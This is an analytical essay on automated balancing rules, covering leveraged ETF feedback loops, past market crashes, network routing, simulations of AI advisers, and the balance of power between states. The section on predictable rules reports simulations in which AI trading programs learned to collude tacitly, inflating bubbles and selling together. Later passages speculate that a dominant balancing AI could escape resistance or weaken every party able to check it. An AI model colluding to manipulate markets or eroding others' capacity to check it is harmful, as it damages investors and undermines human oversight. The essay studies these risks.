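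Each of these funds follows a balancing rule that closes the gap between its actual and target proportions. The correction is always negative feedback on the fund's own proportion, but it is negative feedback on the market price only if the multiple is between 0 and 1. A developer who tested only whether an agent closes its own gap would miss this difference.

The fund's accounts may not show the effect of its trades either. *Measuring Longer-Horizon Leveraged ETF Performance* (2026) points out that when a fund trades at the official closing price, that price already includes any effect of the trades. Suppose a fund with a multiple of 2 starts with assets of 100. The share it tracks starts at 100 and ends the second day at 112, but the fund's buying raises the first day's close from 110 to 111. The fund then ends with 124.20 instead of 124.36, although it hit its target on both days and recorded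 no trading loss.

### How size turns the rule into a spiral

Zhao (2026), in *Preying on Leveraged ETFs*, measures the danger with a "loop gain", the further price change, in percent, that the funds' trades cause for each 1 percent change. (An ETF, or exchange-traded fund, is a fund whose shares trade on an exchange.) If the loop gain is 0.5, a 1 percent rise makes the funds buy enough to add another 0.5 percent. That rise makes them buy enough to add 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total rise of 2 percent. A loop gain of ℓ below 1 multiplies the original change by 1/(1 − ℓ). At 1 or above, the price change grows without limit unless other traders step in.

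The loop gain is the sum of *L*(*L* − 1)*A* over all the funds, multiplied by how far each unit of trading moves the price. Doubling the funds' assets therefore has the same effect as halving the market's capacity to absorb trades. A fund can become destabilizing without growing if other traders withdraw.

For a fund with 60 percent in shares, the loop gain is negative and size is less of a problem, but a very large fund can still destabilize the market if it relies on old prices. If a fund with a loop gain of −1.2 sizes its order using the price at which it trades, it reduces a rise of 10 percent to about 4.5 percent. If it uses the previous day's price, its sales turn the 10 percent rise into a 12 percent fall, and its next purchases then cause a 14.4 percent rise. The swings keep growing, as feedback theory predicts for a high gain with a delay.

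### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a method of limiting a pension fund's losses by selling shares as their prices fell. One simple version sets a floor under the portfolio's value and holds a multiple of the excess over that floor in shares. With a portfolio of 100, a floor of 80 and a multiple of 3, the fund holds 60 in shares and 40 in cash. If shares fall by 10 percent, the excess drops from 20 to 14 and the target shareholding from 60 to 42. The fund still holds 54, so it sells 12, a fifth of the original value of its shares. An ordinary 60/40 fund that started with the same holdings would buy 2.4 to bring shares back to 60 percent of its portfolio.

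*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a study of AI financial advisers, reports that institutions managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares with such formulas in October 1987. According to the official inquiry (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988), share prices fell by about 10 percent in the three trading days before Monday, October 19. The formulas called for sales of at least $12 billion, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Some other institutions expected the remaining sales and sold first. On Monday, the insurers sold about $2 billion of shares and about $4 billion of futures. Their futures sales made up more than 40 percent of the futures trading that did not involve the exchange's floor traders. The Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 percent that day.

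Economists still disagree about how much of this fall the formulas caused. The insurers' $2 billion was less than a tenth of that day's sales on the New York Stock Exchange. Richard Roll (1988) found that 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20 percent that month, including many where portfolio insurance was rare. Gennotte and Leland (1990) argued that a modest amount of mechanical selling can cause a crash if other traders mistake it for a response to bad news. Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer (1992) argued that traders had underestimated how much of the earlier buying was mechanical, so prices were too high before the crash. If either explanation is right, the rule was dangerous partly because other traders could not easily see it, and a powerful agent that announced its rule would do less harm.

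### The sell program of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, focuses on one automated sale. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. Its program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This rule targets a fixed proportion of trading volume and does not depend on a gap between parties.

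High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. It sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. In the last 14 seconds of that period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The futures had fallen by more than 5 percent in under five minutes when the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices then began to recover, although the program was still selling.

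The exchange's operator, CME Group, disputed the emphasis on this order, saying that it made up less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was running and that more than half of the sales took place as prices rose. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found that the high-speed firms did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. US authorities later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, which they said had contributed to the fall. He pleaded guilty to fraud and "spoofing" in 2016. The program was probably one of several causes.

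The same company had sold as many contracts within the previous year without causing a crash. That sale took more than five hours and accounted for price and time as well as volume. The comparison suggests that the program's selling quickly and without regard to price mattered more than the size of the order, though traders were already nervous on May 6, which may explain part of the difference.

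### Volatility funds on February 5, 2018

The VIX is an index of how much traders expect US share prices to fluctuate, and it usually rises when shares fall. By 2018, investors could buy leveraged and inverse products that tracked futures on the VIX. The largest inverse product, XIV, had nearly $2 billion in assets and a multiple of −1.

Inverse products have to make very large trades when the price they track jumps. If VIX futures rise by 50 percent, a product with assets of 100 and a multiple of −1 has 50 left and an exposure of −150. To restore its multiple, it must buy 100, an amount equal to its starting assets. Leveraged products on the same futures also have to buy.

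On February 5, the S&P 500 fell by about 4 percent and the VIX rose by 20 points to 37. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Quarterly Review* of March 2018, traders could work out during the day that the products would need to buy futures late in the afternoon, and as prices rose, the products needed to buy even more. At 4:08 p.m., 115,862 VIX futures, roughly a quarter of the entire market, changed hands in one minute. XIV lost more than 80 percent of its value, and its issuer, Credit Suisse, closed it.

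The products' effect on VIX futures is fairly clear, but their effect on shares is not. The largest jump in the futures came after the stock exchange closed at 4:00 p.m., so it can't explain that day's fall in shares. The Bank's account does link the two markets, since dealers who sold VIX futures could protect themselves by selling share futures. But evidence from ordinary days suggests milder effects on prices. *Trading Before a Committed Rebalance* (Qureshi, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Brøgger, which found that leveraged volatility funds' larger, more predictable trades moved prices less relative to their size.

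### South Korea's leveraged funds in 2026

On May 27, 2026, the Korea Exchange listed sixteen leveraged funds, each tracking either Samsung Electronics or SK Hynix. The two chipmakers made up about half of the country's main share index. The new funds' assets grew from 4.3 trillion to 14 trillion won within three weeks. Funds abroad also tracked the same companies.

SK Hynix fell 9.9 percent on June 5. According to Zhao, leveraged products with assets of 21.5 trillion won then had to sell 4.3 trillion won of its shares, equal to 36 percent of an average day's trading. Most of the selling had to happen in a short window near the close that usually handles about a tenth of the day's trading. Over the following weeks, the required trades averaged 22 percent of all trading in SK Hynix. The index hit a record high on June 22, then had its largest monthly fall on record in July. In the three months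 after the launch, a rule for falls of 8 percent or more halted trading seven times, more than in the previous 26 years combined.

Zhao looked for the funds' effect in how prices responded to overnight US news. For Samsung and SK Hynix, about 75 percent of the first day's response had disappeared by the next day's close, and their prices then swung back and forth for several days. This did not happen to the same two shares before the funds launched, to other Korean shares, or to US shares and indices with leveraged funds.

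These swings repeat, but each is smaller than the last. In Zhao's estimates, SK Hynix's closing price moved by about 1.69 percent for each 1 percent justified by public news, and investors corrected 88 percent of the error overnight. This correction also changed the price, so the funds had to trade again and the price overshot in the other direction. After good news worth 10 percent, the error would be 6.9 percentage points at the first close, then −3.4, 1.6 and −0.8 at the next three closes. In the simplest version of Zhao's model, SK Hynix briefly crossed the point at which such swings no longer die out. Zhao reconstructed the episode with a version that assumes large orders move the price less than proportionally, and in that version the stock stays within the stable range every day.

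The reconstruction also suggests that without the funds' feedback, SK Hynix's annualized volatility, a standard measure of how much a price fluctuates, would have been 100.0 percent instead of 136.7 percent in the nine weeks after the launch. Its price fell by 50.1 percent from peak to trough in July, but would have fallen by 43.5 to 49.2 percent without it. The funds therefore explain a good part of the swings but little of the decline. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only two companies over nine weeks, when investors were also reassessing the value of AI chipmakers.

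### Traffic that moved all at once

Automated rebalancing also occurs in computer networks, which have no prices or speculators. In 1979 the ARPANET, the US research network that preceded the internet, adopted a routing method in which each node measured the delay on its links, averaged it over ten seconds and reported the average to the other nodes. Every node then sent its traffic along the route with the lowest total delay. The rule was meant to shift traffic from crowded links to quiet ones.

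Routing traffic over whichever link is reported to be faster can work well under light loads but not under heavy ones. Suppose two parallel links can each carry 100 units and the traffic between two regions is 120. If all of it uses link A, A is overloaded and B is idle. The next report shows that B is faster, so all the nodes switch to B, which is then overloaded while A is idle. The traffic can keep switching forever, even though 60 units on each link would cause no congestion. No single node is powerful, but they all respond to the same report in the same way, so together they act like one large agent.

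Khanna and Zinky described the repair in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (1989). From 1987, nodes reported a cost for each link based on how heavily it was used. A busy link's cost could be at most about three times that of an idle one, and it could change only a little with each update. These limits lowered the gain and kept traffic from shifting all at once, because a small increase in a link's cost diverts only the traffic that has an almost equally good alternative. After the change, average delays fell by almost half even though the network was carrying more traffic.

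### Why the crashes alone prove little

People who study a crash look backwards from it for a cause, so they can easily overlook all the days when the same rule did no visible harm. Portfolio insurance operated for several years before October 1987, programs that sell a share of trading volume run every day, and the ARPANET's old method lasted for most of a decade.

Leveraged funds have an especially long track record. In the US they date from 2006, and those that bet on rising prices held a record $122 billion in 2025, according to *The Costs and Benefits of Leveraged ETFs* (Murray and Sammon, 2026). Murray and Sammon estimate that funds based on broad share indices earned their investors more than $100 billion, over $40 billion more than the same investments would have earned without leverage. This estimate measures the benefit to investors, not the effect on the market, but it is hard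 to reconcile with the idea that the rule itself quickly leads to collapse.

A case study can therefore show how a rule can contribute to a crash, but not how likely a crash is or, usually, whether the crash would have happened without the rule. Zhao gets closer to an answer by comparing a large case with many small ones. The loop gain averaged 0.58 for SK Hynix and 0.22 for Samsung in the main calibration. On a slightly different measure that allows comparison between countries, it was between 0.03 and 0.10 for all but one of the US companies with leveraged funds. The same formula had a much greater effect at one size than at another, as one would expect if the effect depends on power relative to the market.

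None of these cases involved a single AI agent. The Korean funds had many owners and managers, but their trades added up as if one party had made them, because all the funds used the same formula and closing price.

### AI financial advisers

Kohli uses a calibrated simulation to study what would happen if AI agents managed investments for millions of clients, since such agents don't yet trade on a large scale. The simulation draws daily price changes from the real returns of 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022, and adds the effect of the agents' own trades. The agents follow programmed rules, and their views agree with one another about as much as those of real language models do.

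Each agent aims to keep between 30 and 90 percent of a client's money in shares, depending on the client. A fixed target stabilizes prices because the agent buys shares when they fall. But half of the agents also reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30 percent of them halve their holdings when a client has lost more than 15 percent. These safety features can destabilize the market by making agents sell during a crash. Suppose a client normally has 60 percent in shares and accepts a volatility of 12 percent. If volatility rises to 24 percent during a crash, the agent cuts the target to 30 percent and sells half of the shares, while a plain 60/40 rule would buy.

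In Kohli's model, when agents manage 1 percent of the market, their trades push the index down by more than 0.62 percent over five days only 1 percent of the time. The size of this rare fall rises to 1.41 percent when they manage 5 percent of the market and 2.16 percent when they manage 15 percent. It rises without a sudden jump because the model assumes that larger orders move the price less than proportionally.

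Kohli also simulated traditional automated advisers with the same views. They review each client once every 21 trading days on a staggered schedule, so they review about 5 percent of clients each day. The AI agents check every client daily and trade immediately. The AI agents' worst falls were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the traditional advisers', depending on their share of the market. These ratios are rough. At a 5 percent share, the estimate is 1.82 with a margin of error of 0.79, so the true difference could be small.

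Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10 percent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, from a fall of 39.7 percent, by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they made the low 1.5 percentage points shallower because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. They barely changed ordinary volatility, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the risk.

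### Traders who exploit a predictable rule

A fixed rule lets others calculate what an agent will do next. Suppose good news justifies a price rise of 10 percent. A leveraged fund with assets of 100 and a multiple of 2 has to buy 20 at the close. If speculators buy in the morning and push the rise to 12 percent, the fund has to buy 24, and the speculators can profit by selling to it at the inflated price.

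Zhao finds that this can happen without any plot. In the model, no speculator is large enough to move the price alone, and each simply buys ahead of a purchase that everyone can foresee. This early buying accounts for roughly a quarter of the overshoot in the two Korean shares and about 10 percent of what the fund investors lost to the feedback. An investment of 10,000 won in a fund with a multiple of 2 on SK Hynix was worth 4,790 won after nine weeks, compared with 6,554 won in the reconstruction without feedback.

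AI speculators might learn to create bubbles. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes simulations in which learning programs traded with investors who bought after prices rose and sold after they fell. The programs planned ahead by considering how a trade would change their later opportunities. When the other investors responded strongly to prices, the programs learned to buy together, create a bubble and then sell together. They did this without communicating or being told to cooperate.

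This kind of coordination is harder than ordinary price-fixing. Once a bubble is large, every speculator is tempted to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who broke the pattern. The programs solved this problem with rules that responded to certain price movements. Goldstein (2026), who worked on the same research, explains that it used simulations because data on real AI traders are limited, and adds that early theoretical work suggests human traders may still have the advantage in many cases. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) shows mathematically that learning agents can amplify the effect of investors who follow price trends.

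Predictability can also make a large order cheaper, because other traders who know it is coming can prepare to meet it. Qureshi proves that when the set of traders is fixed, a better public forecast of a single order never raises its expected cost. The forecast can raise the cost when traders see it before deciding whether to take part. Qureshi assumes that the order's size doesn't depend on the price, which traders can move. A leveraged fund's order does depend on the price, so speculators can enlarge the order by moving the price. Other parties can exploit a balancing agent in the same way whenever they can change the gap it measures and profit from its response.

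### Breaking up the crowd

If the danger comes from many agents acting at the same moment, an obvious remedy is to make them act differently. Kohli tested several ways of doing this with agents managing 5 percent of the market:

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally used AI models instead of one dominant model | none (±5%) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
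| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| A limit on the agents' daily trading after heavy selling | −35% |
| Different risk limits and thresholds for different agents | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients, and it reduced the worst falls by 59 to 70 percent under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. Using several AI models did not reduce the large falls, because the models' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while the falls came when agents with quite different opinions all cut their risk at once. Having several models did help when one of them made a serious error. An error in a model used by 80 percent of agents lowered the market by 1.05 percent, compared with 0.19 percent for a model used by 10 percent.

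The best remedy also depended on the rule. When every agent reduced its holdings in response to volatility, giving agents different limits cut the worst falls by 65 percent, compared with 19 percent for slower trading. When every agent responded to losses, slower trading cut the worst falls by 34 percent, and different limits had no clear effect.

Zhao's result for the Korean funds is less encouraging. In July 2026, the country's financial regulator asked fund managers to spread their trades over the day. In Zhao's simulation, this makes volatility worse because the funds still trade the same total amount, and speculators who work out that total from the morning's news buy earlier.

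The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Kohli's model has no speculators who anticipate the agents' trades, and Kohli acknowledges that such traders could either dampen the selling or profit from it. One change that worked well in the model was varying the agents' limits, which alters who sells at a given point, whereas the Korean request left every fund's formula unchanged.

Other remedies change the formula or limit how much money follows it. Zhao finds that trading twice a day, at the opening for the overnight price change and at the close for the rest, would cut investors' losses by nearly half. Basing the target on an average of past prices would also help, since no single price movement could change it much. However, the funds would miss their daily targets by a wide margin. Hong Kong's regulator let managers choose a lower multiple on a given day. South Korea planned to raise trading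 costs and cap the share of their portfolios that small investors could put into these funds, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout* (2026). Such a cap reduces the loop gain directly if it keeps the funds smaller.

Even a single dominant agent could divide its resources into parts with different thresholds, so that a small change in the gap never triggers its full strength. Kohli's results suggest that this would soften the agent's effect on the system, but Zhao's suggest that others could still exploit the agent if they could calculate its total correction and change it by moving the gap.

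## The historical record of balancing between states

An investment fund follows a written formula, so anyone can work out what it should have traded on a given day. Governments have rarely committed themselves to a fixed rule like this. History still offers evidence of how often states combine against the strongest of them, and of what happened when a strong outsider helped the weaker side. But nearly all of this evidence concerns governments that were free to change their policies, so some of it doesn't apply to an agent bound by a fixed rule.

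### Coalitions against the leading power

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined how often great powers allied against the leading state over the last five centuries. They looked separately at the leading land power in Europe, such as France under Napoleon, and the leading sea power in the world, which for long periods was Britain and later the United States. Great powers often formed coalitions against the leading land power, but much less often against the leading sea power.

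Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that the great powers systematically opposed leading land powers only when they came close to dominating Europe. In a 2005 paper, they put the threshold at roughly a third of the great powers' total military capabilities. These governments behaved as if they had a wide dead band, ignoring small leads and reacting to large ones. The European record therefore does not test the behavior of an agent that responds to every small lead.

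At sea, greater concentration of power led to fewer and smaller opposing coalitions, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. If they are right, governments were judging how the leader would use its strength as well as how much it had. A rule based only on strength leaves out how that strength would be used. The finding also suggests that a dominant AI agent might meet little resistance if it seemed not to want anyone's territory, whether or not it deserved that trust.

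Balancing in Europe did not keep the peace. According to *The Past and Future of War*, Europe's great powers were at war for 95 percent of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Balancing also sometimes failed to protect weak states. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up Poland between 1772 and 1795, partly so that none of them would gain on the others. This would have satisfied a rule that preserved proportions among those three, even though it removed Poland from the system.

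### Systems in which one state took over

Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested the theory outside modern Europe. Their book contains eight case studies, two of them about Rome:

| System | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BCE | Assyria came to dominate the region, then fell to Babylonia and the Medes |
| Greece and Persia | 5th century BCE | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
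| Mediterranean | from about 200 BCE | Rome took over |
| India | about 600–232 BCE | One kingdom, Magadha, grew into the Maurya empire |
| China | to 221 BCE | Qin conquered all its rivals |
| Americas | 1400–1800 CE | Aztec and Inca empires gave way to Spanish rule |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 CE | China headed a fairly stable hierarchy |

The usual outcome was hegemony, which Kaufman and colleagues define as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy. They classify a system as mainly hierarchical if a single state dominates most of it politically and militarily. An alliance counts as balancing only if its purpose is to stop a potential hegemon. A state that joins the potential hegemon against a local rival is "bandwagoning".

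These cases refute the claim that balances form everywhere, but they can't show how often balancing fails, because the editors chose systems that earlier research had neglected. The results are compatible with Levy and Thompson's view that the theory applies to Europe and perhaps to some other self-contained continental systems. As states in Europe's centre grew, new powers from its edges, notably Russia and the United States, entered the system and opposed them, an advantage that many ancient systems lacked.

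A second difference is how easily a conqueror can use what it has conquered. If it governs new territory well, each victory makes the next one easier. Kaufman and colleagues expect a balance to break down more readily under these conditions. An AI agent that could use captured computing power immediately would be an extreme case.

The potential victims also have trouble acting together. Suppose a rising state has a strength of 40 and five others have 12 each. Any four of them are stronger than the rising state, with a combined 48, but three have only 36. Each state would like to be the one that stays out, and the rising state can bribe a second to stay out too. Victoria Hui, who wrote the chapter on China, emphasizes how expansionist states use such divide-and-conquer tactics against both coalitions and individual rivals.

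A balancing agent with a strength of 15 that always joined the coalition would help. Three states and the agent have a combined strength of 51, so the coalition could win even if two states stayed at home. But the agent's support gives the states a reason to do less. If three stay at home, the other two and the agent have a combined strength of 39, and the coalition loses.

### Two ways to score the same history

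Scholars looking at the same events can disagree about whether balancing took place. Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, traces part of the dispute to a confusion between behaviour and outcome. If one state arms itself enough to offset a rising rival while three others do nothing, the system is balanced even though most states failed to balance.

Balancing against Napoleon failed for years if judged by how states behaved, but succeeded if judged by the final outcome. Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, argue that Napoleon was as great a threat to the international system as the Soviet Union later was, yet states balanced against the Soviet Union and not against him. Much of the record supports this. Prussia stayed out of the war in 1805, Austria stayed out in 1806, and Russia was France's ally when Austria fought in 1809.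 Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria did not all fight Napoleon at once until August 1813, but they then defeated him within a year.

The outcome seems the better test for a designer of a balancing agent, if it includes the damage along the way. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon thinks that at most a "weak" version of balance-of-power theory can be saved, and that scholars should study balancing without assuming it is the norm.

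Fiammenghi also explains why balancing might stop just when it is most needed. In his account, a state's security first rises with its power, because it can deter rivals and attract allies. Beyond some point, more power makes it less secure, because allies desert it and opponents mobilize. Beyond a second point, no coalition could defeat it, so the others side with it and its security rises again. Other parties could therefore correct a balancing agent's mistakes while its power was between the two points, but would have little reason to try once it had passed the second.

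### When the weak invite a strong outsider

According to *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, when one power in a three-power system suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race to prey on it. One of its cases is the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BCE, where the main powers were Egypt, Macedon and the Seleucid empire. When Egypt weakened at the end of the century, the other two attacked its possessions. Two smaller states, Pergamon and Rhodes, felt threatened and asked Rome for help.

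Rome defeated Macedon in 197 BCE, declared the Greeks free and withdrew its army within three years. It soon returned to fight the Seleucids. By 146 BCE Macedonia was a Roman province, and no state in the region could resist Rome. Each intervention against a strong state had removed a power that might have restrained Rome.

Rome's takeover shows that states that ask for help may have no way to end the intervention. It doesn't show that an agent with a balancing rule would also take over, because Rome had its own ambitions and followed no such rule. But an AI agent whose only instruction is to oppose the stronger side could also weaken, one after another, every party able to oppose it.

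### Britain as the outside balancer

Britain is the standard example of an outside power that held the balance without conquering the system. In 1907 Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, described its balancing rule when he wrote that England had kept the balance by "throwing her weight now in this scale and now in that", always against the strongest state or group.

Hans Morgenthau argued in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that a balancer has no permanent friends, so neither side can count on its support and both have a reason to moderate their demands. The wars against Louis XIV and Napoleon fit the idea that Britain opposed whoever threatened to dominate Europe. Britain also paid its allies about £66 million in subsidies between 1793 and 1815, which let it adjust its support without committing its whole strength to one place.

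Paul Schroeder, a historian of European diplomacy, disputed this account. He argued that peace after 1815 depended more on restraint and shared rules among the great powers than on a balance of power, and that Britain and Russia were too dominant for the system to count as balanced. If he was right, Britain may have received credit for stability that had other causes.

Crowe's description may also have been partly an argument, since he was urging his government to stand firm against Germany, and a long tradition of opposing the strongest state helped his case. Andersen's *Genealogy of the Balance of Power* traces how people used the idea of a balance of power rhetorically, beginning in England, where it grew out of a domestic republican tradition.

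Britain's conduct was less regular than his description. It stayed out of the wars of 1866 and 1870, through which Prussia created a united Germany and replaced France as the strongest land power. A fixed rule of helping the weaker side might have done worse in 1870. Many observers expected France to win, so an agent relying on their estimates would have begun by helping Prussia. Within seven weeks the Prussians had captured the French emperor, and the agent would have had to change sides during the war.

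### Uncertainty in July 1914

Morgenthau's argument depends on both sides being unsure what the balancer will do. In 1914, uncertainty about Britain may have made war more likely. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, gave the German ambassador his first clear warning on 29 July that Britain might not stand aside if France became involved. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, then urged Austria-Hungary to hold back, but it was already at war with Serbia.

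The Italian historian Luigi Albertini blamed Grey for not giving this warning earlier. The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar criticism in *1914 Revisited* (1986), and the chancellor's reaction supports them. But German generals already expected that Britain might fight, and they thought its small army would make little difference to a short war. An earlier warning might therefore have changed the chancellor's mind but not the generals'.

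Grey also had a reason to be vague, because a firm promise to France and Russia could have encouraged them to take more risks. Timothy Crawford's *Pivotal Deterrence* (2003) analyses this problem, in which a third party tries to hold back two rivals by keeping both unsure of its support. Grey failed at this, though Bismarck, the German chancellor, had managed it in the 1870s.

This debate is mostly about flexible statecraft. An agent with a published rule would not leave others guessing about its intentions, so it would avoid the danger Albertini described. But it would no longer restrain others in the way Morgenthau valued, since any party that knew it was the weaker one could count on support however recklessly it behaved. Others could also still be unsure which side the agent would consider weaker.

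### Help for the weaker side in civil wars

Civil wars give researchers many more cases. Patrick Regan's *Third-Party Interventions and the Duration of Intrastate Conflicts* (2002) covers 150 conflicts between 1945 and 1999, 101 of which had outside intervention. Wars with intervention generally lasted longer. Among them, wars tended to be shorter when the intervention favoured either the government or its opponents than when it was neutral.

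In *Killing Time* (2000), Dylan Balch-Lindsay and Andrew Enterline studied 152 civil wars between 1820 and 1992 and found that the extremely long ones tended to be those in which outsiders supported both sides about equally. With Kyle Joyce, they later analysed 213 civil wars between 1816 and 1997 and found that help to one side brought that side victory sooner, while help to both sides delayed a negotiated settlement.

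A simple model of attrition shows why equality could prolong a war. Suppose that each side continuously destroys enemy strength at a monthly rate equal to a tenth of its own current strength. The stronger side starts with 60 and the weaker with 40, and an outsider adds to the weaker side's strength once, at the beginning:

| Help | Starting strengths | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 | Stronger side wins after 8.0 months |
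| 10 | 60 and 50 | Stronger side wins after 12.0 months |
| 20 | 60 and 60 | Nobody wins |
| 40 | 60 and 80 | Side with help wins after 9.7 months |
| 80 | 60 and 120 | Side with help wins after 5.5 months |

An agent that aims for equality chooses the worst row in the table, where both sides have lost 90 percent of their strength after 23 months and are still fighting. Offsetting help also prolongs the war. If outsiders add 20 to each side, the strengths rise from 60 and 40 to 80 and 60, and the war lasts 9.7 months instead of 8.0.

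The model leaves out negotiation, which is the best argument for keeping the two sides equal. If both sides see that they can't win, they may agree to stop fighting, and the agent could offer to guarantee the agreement. But the finding that help to both sides delayed settlements suggests that equality doesn't reliably lead to agreement.

The statistics can't establish how much of the difference intervention caused, because outsiders choose which wars to enter. Stephen Gent (2008) argues in *Going In When It Counts* that states tend to intervene for governments that face strong rebels. These wars would be hard to win anyway, so the help looks less effective than it was. Many interveners also have their own aims, and David Cunningham found in *Blocking Resolution* (2010) that wars last longer when an outside state brings a separate agenda, which a settlement then has to satisfy as well. A balancing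 agent would have no such agenda, so it might prolong wars less than these states did. But it would have to enter every war in which it measured a gap, including those that governments wisely avoided.

### Rebels who expect rescue

Outside help can affect whether a war starts. Alan Kuperman (2008), in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, argues that leaders in Bosnia and Kosovo challenged much stronger opponents in the 1990s partly because they expected other states to rescue them. His evidence includes interviews with people involved in these decisions. In Kosovo, Albanian rebels attacked Serbian forces, which retaliated against civilians, and NATO bombed Serbia in 1999. Before withdrawing, Serbian forces drove out hundreds of thousands of Albanians.

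Suppose a group would gain 50 from a successful rebellion and lose 100 from a failed one, and has a 20 percent chance of winning alone. Its expected loss from rebelling alone is 70, so it does not rebel. If rescue would guarantee victory, the group gains by rebelling once it thinks the chance of rescue is above about 58 percent.

Kuperman's critics doubt that many groups reason this way. Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams argue in *On the Limits of Moral Hazard* (2012) that the theory does not explain the wider pattern of armed conflicts and mass atrocities. Groups often rebel because of repression, and rescue has been too rare for them to rely on it. This is a reasonable objection to a general theory based on a few cases, but the expectation of help may still have mattered in those cases.

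The objection is weaker for a balancing agent. If governments rescue one group in ten, the group in the example stays quiet. An agent that always rescues the weaker side, and is strong enough to succeed, raises the chance of rescue to 100 percent. But the stronger side can foresee this too, and may make concessions to avoid a war it would lose. Reliable rescue could therefore reduce the number of wars, provided the stronger side concedes early and the weaker side doesn't respond by demanding more.

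Kuperman's remedy is to withhold help from armed rebels unless the state's retaliation is grossly disproportionate, and to reward peaceful movements instead. This requires an outsider to judge how each side behaved, which is not a factor in a rule based only on relative strength.

### Which side is weaker?

All these studies need a measure of power, and so would the agent. In 1914, which alliance was stronger depended on the measure. According to Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), France and Russia had about 2.3 million soldiers and sailors, while Germany and Austria-Hungary had 1.3 million. But Germany and Austria-Hungary produced about 20 million tonnes of steel in 1913, compared with 9 million for France and Russia. If an agent in Britain's position always joined the weaker side, it would have joined Germany if it measured power by military personnel and France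 if it measured power by steel production.

Combining several measures does not remove the problem. Researchers on war widely use the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages each state's share of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. The index ranked the Soviet Union above the United States for most of the 1980s. An agent that relied on it would have supported the United States as the weaker side until shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed.

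Errors of this kind could be most dangerous when the two sides are nearly equal. Moul used relations between the European great powers from 1815 to 1939 to test whether great powers with no physical separation between them fight as they approach parity. He assumes that nobody can measure power precisely. An error of 10 percent leaves no doubt about who is ahead when the strengths are 80 and 40, but could lead both sides to believe that they would win when the strengths are 52 and 48. A balancing agent would deliberately move the parties towards near parity, and would often be unable to tell which was ahead.
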